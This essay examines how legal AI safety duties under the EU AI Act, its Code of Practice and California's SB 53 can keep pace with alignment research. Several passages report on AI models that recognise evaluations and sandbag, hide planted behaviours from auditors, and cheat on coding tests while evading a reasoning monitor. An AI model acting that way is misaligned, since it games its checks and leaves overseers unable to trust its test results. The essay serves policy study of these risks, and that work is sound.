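# How AI safety duties can be updated as alignment science improves

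## What an AI safety duty requires and why it goes out of date

An AI safety duty is a legal obligation on the developer of an AI model to assess, reduce or report the risks that the model creates. The European Union enacted one in 2024 in its AI Act. California followed in 2025 with SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish their plans for assessing catastrophic risks. Such laws require companies to test and control AI models, but researchers are still working out how to do that. A requirement that was sensible when it was enacted can therefore be too weak or mistaken a year or two later.

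It is slow to amend the law each time a safety duty goes out of date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the chapter on general-purpose models (the kind behind ChatGPT) was added only during negotiations, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The first amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the regulation is dated 8 July 2026. Eight months is quick for a legislature, but AI developers release several models in that time.

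Drafters therefore look for ways to let somebody other than the legislature revise the duty. AI companies are the obvious source of advice because they know the methods best, but they also gain the most from a lenient duty.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 binds the providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The full definition is in *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. A systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and its effects on health, security, fundamental rights or society can spread at scale.

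A model can enter this class in two ways. The law presumes that it belongs there if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used in training, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules under the Act assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall into the class, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have to comply because the rules apply regardless of where a company is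 headquartered.

These providers have four duties, on top of the paperwork that the Act demands from every maker of general-purpose models:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
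- They must keep track of serious incidents, such as deaths or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the authorities without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- They must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Office could not compel anyone to comply until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

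The Office can now demand documents, get access to a model and evaluate it, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The European Commission nonetheless calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice, and reserves the formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve.

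Article 55 does not specify what a good evaluation looks like. That detail is in a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, which independent experts wrote after several rounds of comment from companies, civil society and other specialists. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

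### Alignment and its unfinished methods

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developers and users intend. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program so that it passes its automatic checks. A misaligned agent might instead edit the checks so that the broken program passes.

Article 55 does not mention misalignment, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. It lists four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must examine for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause. For a company that relies on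 the code, the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk therefore includes looking for misalignment.

Testing for misalignment is harder than testing for a dangerous skill. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, the testers know it can do so. When they test for alignment, they always have to infer from the behaviour they observe how the model will act across millions of later tasks, including some where nobody is watching and some where it would gain from misbehaving. That inference is the weak part of the test. A law that went further and required developers to *achieve* alignment would face a worse version of this problem, since neither the company nor the regulator could establish that the company had succeeded.

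The code's drafters acknowledged this in a recital that describes finding the most effective methods for ensuring the safety of these models as "an evolving challenge". The question was still open a year later, in July 2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed system evaluations, the assessment of loss-of-control risk, and verification (checking that a system works as specified) as research topics. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), neither the code nor SB 53 even defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight. For AI used inside a company, that paper's own definition depends on whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to internal code. A model could pass a shutdown test and still count as a loss of control under that definition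 if it had already made thousands of changes that nobody could trace.

One response is that legislators should wait until the methods are ready. The code instead invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Acting early also has a practical benefit, because a company with a legal duty to test has a reason to pay for better tests. However, a premature requirement can keep a poor method in use and give the public an assurance that the method cannot support. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the requirement can be changed later without too much difficulty or expense. If it can, an early and imperfect duty does limited harm, and the case for waiting is much weaker.

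### Three things an update can change

Updating the duty can mean changing which companies it covers, what they must do, or what proof the regulator accepts that they have done it. Changing one of these normally leaves the other two unchanged, though people tend to confuse them.

Moving the compute threshold changes which models are covered but does not improve the tests they face. The Commission could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP by delegated act, a kind of EU rule that needs no new legislation. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then no longer be covered, unless the Commission designated it individually. The provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have the same four duties as before and could rely on the same code. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would bring in more companies and subject them to whatever alignment tests already existed, good or bad.

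The Omnibus changed what companies must do. It added a ninth entry to the Act's list of banned practices, covering AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and this ban took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The compute threshold stayed at 10^25, and Article 55 kept its four duties. Article 55 could gain a fifth duty, such as testing a model for misalignment before the company's own staff start using it. It would apply to the same 5 to 15 providers. But the code has no chapter for it, so until somebody wrote one, each company would have to invent its own way of showing compliance, and the AI Office would have to judge each attempt separately.

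Proof is the least visible of the three and the closest to the science. Under Article 55, companies may rely on the code only until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Complying with such a standard brings a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator starts by assuming that the company meets the duty, as far as the standard covers it. The code carries no such presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament briefing. If it did, and the standard replaced the code, companies would still owe the same four duties in the same words, but what they had to do to satisfy the regulator might change a great deal. Most progress in alignment research would reach the law this way, through better criteria for what counts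 as having assessed the risk.

### When a method stops working

AI safety duties may need updating because stricter methods become available or because existing methods become less effective. A test can lose its value if its questions leak into the data on which companies train their models, or if models become able to tell that they are being tested and behave accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Samwald and colleagues anticipated this. Their definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. They also require signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if protective measures have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective.

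A small calculation with invented figures shows how much a test can lose. Suppose that one new model in five is dangerously misaligned, that a sound model passes a certain test 95% of the time, and that a misaligned one passes 10% of the time. Among the models that pass, the misaligned share is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.026$$

so a pass reduces the probability of misalignment from 20% to under 3%. Now let the misaligned models learn to recognise the test, so that they pass 90% of the time:

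$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.19$$

A pass now lowers the probability only from 20% to 19%, even though the test has the same questions and pass mark. Yet the industry's results look better than before, because more models pass.

If a law or standard names that test, companies go on running it and regulators go on accepting it. An updating procedure therefore has to include a way to suspend a test. Suspension removes an item from what companies must show, so it can look like deregulation, and a company might welcome it for that reason. A drafter who worries about backsliding may add a ratchet, a rule under which requirements can only become stricter, but a crudely worded ratchet would keep the outdated test in force. Suspending a test withdraws one form of proof but leaves the duty to assess and mitigate the risk unchanged. Somebody must still decide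 what companies have to show in the meantime, or there will be no agreed way to check whether they are meeting the duty.

### Six questions to ask of any updating mechanism

Legislators have tried many ways to keep rules current, including flexible wording, fixed review dates, expiry dates, powers delegated to a regulator, expert panels and treaty procedures. The same six questions apply to each.

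1. Who decides? It may be a legislature, a regulator, a standards body, a committee of experts or, where the wording is loose enough, the company itself. The answer should include anyone who can block the decision.

2. On what evidence? The decision-maker may depend on what companies choose to disclose or may be able to run its own tests. It also matters who carries the burden of proof when the evidence is mixed, as it usually is in alignment research: those who want the change, or those who oppose it.

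3. How fast? The relevant time runs from the moment the evidence exists to the day companies must behave differently. It includes drafting, consultation, any period for a veto, and the transition period at the end, which people often forget to count.

4. In which direction can the rule move? Some mechanisms only tighten, some only loosen, and some do both but ask for more votes or more evidence one way than the other.

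5. What is the default, meaning what happens if nobody acts? The old duty may continue, lapse or tighten automatically. Inaction is common enough for this to matter a great deal. European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes AI for hiring and credit scoring, and then missed an extended deadline in August 2025. Legislators cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties themselves, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

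6. How can firms influence the outcome? They can supply the evidence, comment on drafts, second staff, lobby, go to court or simply delay. Not all of this is improper, since companies hold the models and run most of the tests, and a regulator who refused to listen would decide in ignorance. The worry is capture, in which the regulator's decisions come to follow the interests of the firms it regulates. A mechanism is more exposed to it when the companies that supply the information also control the timing, or choose the people who judge it.

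## Writing the duty so that it follows the state of the art

A legislature can word a safety duty so that what it requires changes as the science improves, without an amendment. Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act does this by requiring providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A provider that ran a good misalignment test in 2025 could breach this duty by running the same test in 2027 if researchers had published better ones in between. Tests that stop working also drop out without an amendment, because a test that models have learned to recognise no longer counts as state of the art.

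Lawyers used this device long before AI. In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the licensing of a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. German law allowed a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions that the "state of science and technology" made necessary, and a lower court doubted that parliament could use such a vague standard for such a dangerous technology. The Constitutional Court upheld the wording because fixing the details in a statute would have frozen the level of protection. It also ranked three formulas found in German legislation by strictness. "Generally accepted rules of technology", the least strict, require what most practitioners already do. The "state of the art" requires what the most advanced practitioners can do, even if most others can't do it yet. The "state of science and technology" can require a precaution that engineers cannot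 yet build, in which case the regulator must refuse the licence.

The AI Act uses the middle formula. This matters for alignment because a provider that applies the best existing tests meets the wording of Article 55(1)(a) even if those tests are poor. They may well be, since evidence that AI risk management practices work in the real world remains limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Under the nuclear formula, a developer that could not show a model to be safe would have to keep it off the market. The Code of Practice goes some way towards that. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of their own evaluations. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

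### What counts as the state of the art

The Act does not define "state of the art", but the code's Safety and Security chapter does. Its glossary, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines the term as the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. A company therefore cannot defend an evaluation just by showing that its competitors run the same one. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced models, also interprets the code as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practices in its template for safety frameworks.

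Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods when they evaluate a model, work out how a risk could materialise, and estimate its probability and severity. The same standard applies to elicitation, in which testers try to bring out everything a model can do, and the techniques must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. For safety mitigations, the code requires only "appropriate" measures. Under the glossary, a company can meet that requirement with best practices, the state of the art or something newer, as long as the measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose. According to a recital, appropriate measures will "often" have to be state of the art, but the duty to look for misalignment still follows research more closely than the duty to mitigate it.

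According to Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, neither the Act nor the code explains how to decide which methods are at the forefront, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. They argue that providers alone cannot supply the answers, since the code already defines best practice by what providers accept. Academics, civil society groups and independent experts could all advance the forefront if their claims survive peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts.

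They propose that a new measure should pass three tests. It must be available, meaning that providers can feasibly adopt it. It must be proportionate, meaning that its effect justifies its burden, with heavier burdens allowed where the risk is high or uncertain. And it must be verifiable by people outside the company. If a developer announced that it could catch 95% of a model's deceptive answers by reading the model's internal activity, but nobody else could check the figure, the method would fail the third test. A weaker method that several outside groups had reproduced would remain the state of the art. This precaution is sensible, but it means that the legal standard lags behind the research by however long the checking takes.

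The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) describes a procedure in which the AI Office would assess the measures that people submit, with help from the Scientific Panel, and keep a register of the current state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details. The register would deal with the main complaint against open wording, that a company finds out what the law required only when the regulator disagrees with it. But the AI Office would have to keep the register current, so an updating method that was supposed to need no procedure would depend on one.

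Until there is a register, companies make the first judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices. That is a little too strong for signatories of the code, who must keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular practice, and give both to the AI Office on request. The Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The public has no right to request these records, so outsiders still cannot see why a company considered its tests good enough.

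### Revising the frameworks and the code

Signatories also commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework, which sets out how a company will assess and reduce risks. The yearly reassessment checks whether the framework is adequate and will remain so for the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it. If the framework needs changing, the company must update it "without undue delay", though there is no fixed deadline. It must attach a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update internally. The update does not need the Office's approval.

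The code itself changes more slowly. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter asked the Commission for regular reviews, such as every two years, and for emergency updates with immediate effect in very rare cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) commits the AI Office to a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. It mentions a possible streamlined process and guidance between reviews, but no emergency updates. In February 2026 the Office announced a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026).

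A new version does not bind the companies that signed the old one. The Commission will invite them to sign the updated text, and they may withdraw from the code at any time. If the AI Office made the alignment requirements much stricter, the signatories could decline to sign. A company outside the code has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A company with a large legal department might still prefer this extra work to an expensive new test.

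Until July 2026 the Commission had the stronger option of approving a code and giving it "general validity within the Union", under the original Article 56(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It could do this by implementing act, a binding Commission measure on which a committee of member states votes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed this power. The codes have limited legal effect, so they do not strictly need such approval, according to a recital in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026).

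The amendment also changed who assesses whether the code covers the obligations in the Act. Previously the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did this together. Now the Commission does it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

A revised code can therefore take effect without a committee vote, but the Commission has lost a way of extending it to companies that don't volunteer. It's unclear how much it lost, since nobody established what general validity would have meant for a company that refused to sign. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may still set common rules for the same obligations by implementing act if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. To force better alignment tests on a reluctant industry, the Commission would have to start by declaring the existing code inadequate, which would unsettle the companies relying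 on it.

### A floor set by the best performers

Pollution regulators have tied duties to the best current practice for decades, and they have the advantage of being able to measure it. Section 112(d) of the US Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, covers toxic air pollutants such as benzene and mercury. The Environmental Protection Agency sorts industrial plants into categories and sets limits for each. The limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants on which the agency has data, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

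Lawyers call this minimum the floor. The EPA sets it without considering cost, although it must consider cost if it wants to set a stricter limit. Companies can hardly call a floor of this kind impossible to meet, because it is based on results that competitors' plants have already achieved.

The Act also requires the EPA to review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking account of developments in practices, processes and control technologies. The reviews have often been late. The standard for plants that make synthetic organic chemicals dates from 1994. The EPA finished the first review in 2006 and the next major revision in 2024. In 2017 a federal judge in Washington found the agency overdue on reviews for about 20 industries and set deadlines. Some reviews were still overdue in 2022, when the agency's inspector general told it to draw up a strategy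 for them.

Many reviews also changed little. The 2006 review left the chemical plants' limits unchanged. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the EPA should have recalculated the floor from the plants that were then the best. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008 because the statute requires revision only "as necessary". The floor can therefore still reflect the best plants of the early 1990s. In the reviews it completed around 2020, the EPA typically kept the numerical limits and made smaller changes, such as ending exemptions for start-up and shutdown. The 2024 revision for chemical plants was much stricter, but mainly because scientists had concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas that some of these plants emit, was a far more potent carcinogen than the agency had assumed.

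The words "as necessary" leave a lot to whoever is in office, as the EPA's standard for power plants shows. The EPA reviewed the standard in 2020 and found no reason to tighten it. In 2024 it looked again and cut the particulate limit for existing coal-fired units by two-thirds, noting that most of them already emitted less than the new limit. In 2025, under a new administration, it proposed to repeal the cut. Control technology changed much less over those five years than the EPA's position did. A drafter who wants a minimum standard to keep up with the best performers should require the regulator to recalculate it, not just review it.

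### Best available techniques

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 uses expert agreement where the Americans use an average. A Commission bureau in Seville collects data from plants in an industry. A working group of national officials, companies and environmental organisations then discusses which are the best available techniques (BAT) and what emissions they achieve. "Available" means that an operator could use the technique under economically and technically viable conditions. The Commission adopts the outcome as a binding decision, called the BAT conclusions.

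The next step is worth copying. Within four years of the decision, national authorities must reconsider the permit of every installation whose main activity it covers, update the permit if necessary, and make sure that the installation complies. This process does not depend on the operators' agreement, whereas a review of the AI code can lead only to a revised code that companies may choose to sign.

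The Commission has been slow to produce the decisions. The directive's preamble sets a goal of updating the underlying reference documents every eight years. For large combustion plants, conclusions followed the 2006 document in 2017, and operators had until 2021 to comply. The gap for textile plants ran from 2003 to 2022, and for slaughterhouses from 2005 to 2023.

The conclusions have also been more lenient in practice than they look, because they usually give a range of emission levels and national authorities tended to choose the lenient end. For nitrogen oxides from existing large lignite boilers, the 2017 range ran from under 85 to 175 milligrams per cubic metre, so a permit at the lenient end allowed about twice the pollution of one at the strict end. Authorities could also exempt an installation where local or technical conditions made the cost disproportionate to the benefit. In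 2024 the EU amended the directive to require authorities to set the strictest limit that each installation can achieve with these techniques.

Poland challenged the 2017 conclusions in court, and in January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had applied the wrong voting rules. The court left them in force for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt them again, which meant the plants always had a standard to meet. An AI law could give courts the same option, since a developer may well win a case on procedural grounds while its model is in use.

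### Six developers and one floor

Suppose that a regulator applied the American floor to alignment testing. Testers can measure an alignment test with planted failures: they deliberately build faults into models, such as a habit of sabotaging code when nobody seems to be watching, and count how many the test detects. Six developers report that their tests detect 90, 85, 80, 75, 70 and 40 per cent. There are fewer than 30 of them, so the floor is the average of the best five:

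$$\frac{90 + 85 + 80 + 75 + 70}{5} = 80$$

If the leader reports 60 instead of 90, the floor falls to 74. The developer at 75 now passes without doing anything, though it would have had to improve under honest reporting. Other false reports do more damage:

| What the developers report | Best five reports | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| All six tell the truth | 90, 85, 80, 75, 70 | 80 |
| The leader reports 60 | 85, 80, 75, 70, 60 | 74 |
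| The leader reports 30 | 85, 80, 75, 70, 40 | 70 |
| The top two both report 60 | 80, 75, 70, 60, 60 | 69 |

A false report matters much less in a category of 100 plants. The floor there is the average of the best 12, so if a leader pretends to do badly, the thirteenth plant takes its place. If the leader's true figure is 90 and the thirteenth plant's is 80, the floor moves by less than one point. A false report can move the floor much more when there are only six developers, and the AI Act's heaviest duties may fall on as few as five. With six developers, the average of the best five also differs from the industry average only by leaving out the worst performer.

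A floor alone gives the leading developer little reason to understate its results, because a score of 90 easily clears a floor of 80 and a high floor costs only its rivals money. The rule for new plants could give it a reason. AI developers release new models several times a year, so nearly every model would count as new and would have to match the best performer. If the leader reports 90, each of its later models must reach 90, including models that are better at hiding their faults, whereas if it reports 60, they need to reach only 85, the next-best figure on record. A better test also finds more problems, which the company has to fix before release, so a firm that invents one may keep quiet about it or decide not to develop it.

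Firms in other industries have behaved like this. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control devices, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing it. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean it better than the law required. The carmakers needed an agreement because any one of them could have introduced better technology than the rest, whereas an AI developer with a secret method can hold it back alone.

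The Clean Air Act contains a partial remedy. When the EPA calculates the floor for a large category, it leaves out plants that recently achieved the lowest achievable emission rate, so an operator that upgrades does not immediately tighten the standard for everyone. An AI rule could likewise exclude a newly reported method from the standard for a year, which would reward disclosure but delay the update by a year.

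Self-reported figures are also weak because the percentage depends on how hard the planted failures are to find. A developer that plants crude failures can score 90% with a test that would score 50% on subtle ones. The floor would then favour companies that plant easy failures, and it could rise even while the testing got worse. For emissions, the EPA prescribes how plants take measurements and can order them to run tests. For AI, a regulator could prevent the problem by keeping a secret set of planted failures and running every developer's test on it. That would also make it harder for a company to hide a good test, since it would have to submit a worse one than it uses itself. The AI Office can already run its own evaluations, so it could start building such a set under the existing Act.

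### Frameworks that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 goes further than the EU in leaving the content to the developer. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, and how it takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice. The law lists the topics but sets no test or pass mark. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it changes the text materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. (A state agency will separately review the law's definitions each year.)

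This is the quickest mechanism here, because a company can adopt a new alignment test as soon as its staff trust it, but the company can drop a test just as quickly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since precise and demanding ones carry more legal risk.

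*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how such frameworks change and how much of the change the companies disclose. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every version he could retrieve of the frameworks that twelve developers had published since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven had published at least two versions, and he traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result.

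He then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn about each change. In eight of the pairs the company had published an account. They contained 392 material changes:

- The account did not mention 118 of them at all (30%).
- For another 134 (34%), it named the commitment or its general type but not what had changed or in which direction.
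- It properly identified the remaining 140 (36%).

Zhu calls the first two groups "silent", and together they make up his headline figure of 64%. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230 (75%) were weakenings, which include removing a commitment or moving it to another document or a non-binding section. Of the weakenings, 70% went unmentioned, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial speedup in AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version dropped the number and changed the baseline to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

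The 75% leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If those are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. A new commitment is not necessarily worth as much as the one it replaces, so neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall. Zhu wrote the coding rules, and the independent checks came from AI models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, rather than from human coders. Those models agreed well with him on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it properly. Most of that disagreement concerned partial announcements, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu also stresses that a company's silence about a change is not evidence of its motive, because whoever writes a changelog may describe only the themes of a revision and overlook individual promises.

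SB 53's duty to justify changes took effect on 1 January 2026. In the three pairs completed before that date, 60% of material changes were silent, compared with 67% in the five completed afterwards. These groups are far too small to show that the duty had no effect, but there is no sign of improvement. Zhu's explanation is that a company can say why its framework changed without saying what changed. The EU code's changelog has nearly the same gap, since a company can describe "how and why" in general terms. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change with its direction. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would satisfy this, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter. The AI Office already receives each version, so it could make the comparison itself without waiting for the new duty.

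Anthropic publishes its safety commitments in a Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it committed not to train or release models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and to pause if it could not provide them. Version 3.0, the policy's largest revision, replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic moved many of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it had a significant lead and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

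The company publicly gave four reasons. Tests could neither rule out that models were dangerous nor show the danger clearly enough to persuade others. Governments had turned from regulation towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for the highest levels were more than one company could achieve alone. And if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

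This is a serious justification and would probably satisfy a rule like California's, but it did not list what had changed. Anthropic had published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which the company left 27 out of its account entirely and only partly identified another 31. One omitted change removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company also moved its security-audit commitments into a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording closely follows SB 53, but did not mention the connection in its account.

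Anthropic's argument about competitors also counts against relying on frameworks of this kind. If the main drawback of pausing is that rivals would not pause too, a rule that bound every company would remove much of that drawback. A company cannot write that rule for its competitors, and under SB 53 each competitor is free to make the same revision for the same reason.

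## Deciding when a method is reliable enough to require

A rule that binds every developer can also do more harm than one company's policy, because if it requires a poor alignment test, every developer runs that test and the public trusts the results. Drafters can limit this risk by matching the strength of each duty to the strength of the evidence for its method. The table lists four duties, from least to most demanding.

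| Duty | What the company must do | What somebody should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Report which alignment tests it tried, what they found and where they are weak | That outsiders could use the information |
| Run a named test | Run a particular test and investigate whatever it flags | That the test finds planted failures much more often than it flags sound models, and that an outside group got similar results |
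| Meet a score | Keep the model off the market until it reaches a pass mark | Error rates within narrow margins, including on hard cases, and evidence that a model can't pass by recognising the test or hiding the fault |
| Prove a property | Demonstrate that the model cannot do a certain thing | An exact statement of the property and a method of proof that works on models of that size |

Mistakes do more harm towards the bottom of the table. Disclosing the results of a worthless test wastes some staff time, but setting a legal pass mark on the same test keeps safe models off the market and gives dangerous ones official approval.

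### The evidence each duty needs

A disclosure duty can come first because it doesn't require agreement on which methods work. For example, base models that predict text more accurately also tend to solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less to check. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks every leading developer to publish how these two abilities are related in its own models, as OpenAI has already done. The figures would be useful even though nobody knows what level is safe.

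The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, also wants to begin with the weaker steps. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out AISI's plan to develop best practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. AISI isn't seeking to mandate anything, so it may learn little from developers that prefer not to take part. A legal duty to disclose would cover those developers too.

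Before a law requires a test, someone should have tried it on models with deliberately planted failures. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

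Results varied widely around these averages. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It gave almost no advantage on the hardest models, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training against confessing. A developer testing its own model doesn't know which kind of fault to expect. And since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the exercise produced a detection rate but not the false-alarm rate that a regulator would also need.

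The number of planted failures also matters. If a test catches 16 out of 20, its estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. The smaller trial might justify naming a test, but it can't justify setting a pass mark, because the regulator wouldn't know whether the test misses one dangerous model in 20 or nearly half of them. Much of the published work is even smaller. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in spotting models that deliberately underperform, used ten planted models and one audit team, which was too few to estimate detection rates.

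A company can also reach a pass mark by training its model to hide the fault. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor, an AI that read the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The model cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. A regulator who had set a pass mark on the monitor's reports would have approved the model. The researchers detected the cheating only because they had kept back tests that the model never saw.

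A product that can recognise a test may behave differently in use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the official laboratory cycle and ran the exhaust controls fully only then. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted this in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust of moving cars. Since September 2017 the EU has required on-road tests for new car types as well as laboratory ones. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to, so the same problem can arise even if the developer intends no deception. A similar remedy is to compare a model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in use.

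Nobody can currently prove that a model is aligned, mainly because nobody has an exact mathematical definition of pursuing the goals that developers intend. In 2017 Stanford researchers proved safety properties of small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but those properties were simple conditions on distance, speed and angle. Requiring proof makes more sense for the ordinary software that limits what a model can access. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. A regulator could ask for a similar proof about the software that isolates a model during testing, though this would not show that the model itself is aligned.

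### One test and 1,000 releases

Suppose that companies release 1,000 models, 20 of which hide a dangerous behaviour, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The test flags 16 dangerous models and 49 sound ones. If models learn to recognise the test and detection falls to 30%, it flags only 6 dangerous models but still flags 49 sound ones. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any test for a rare fault.

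| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
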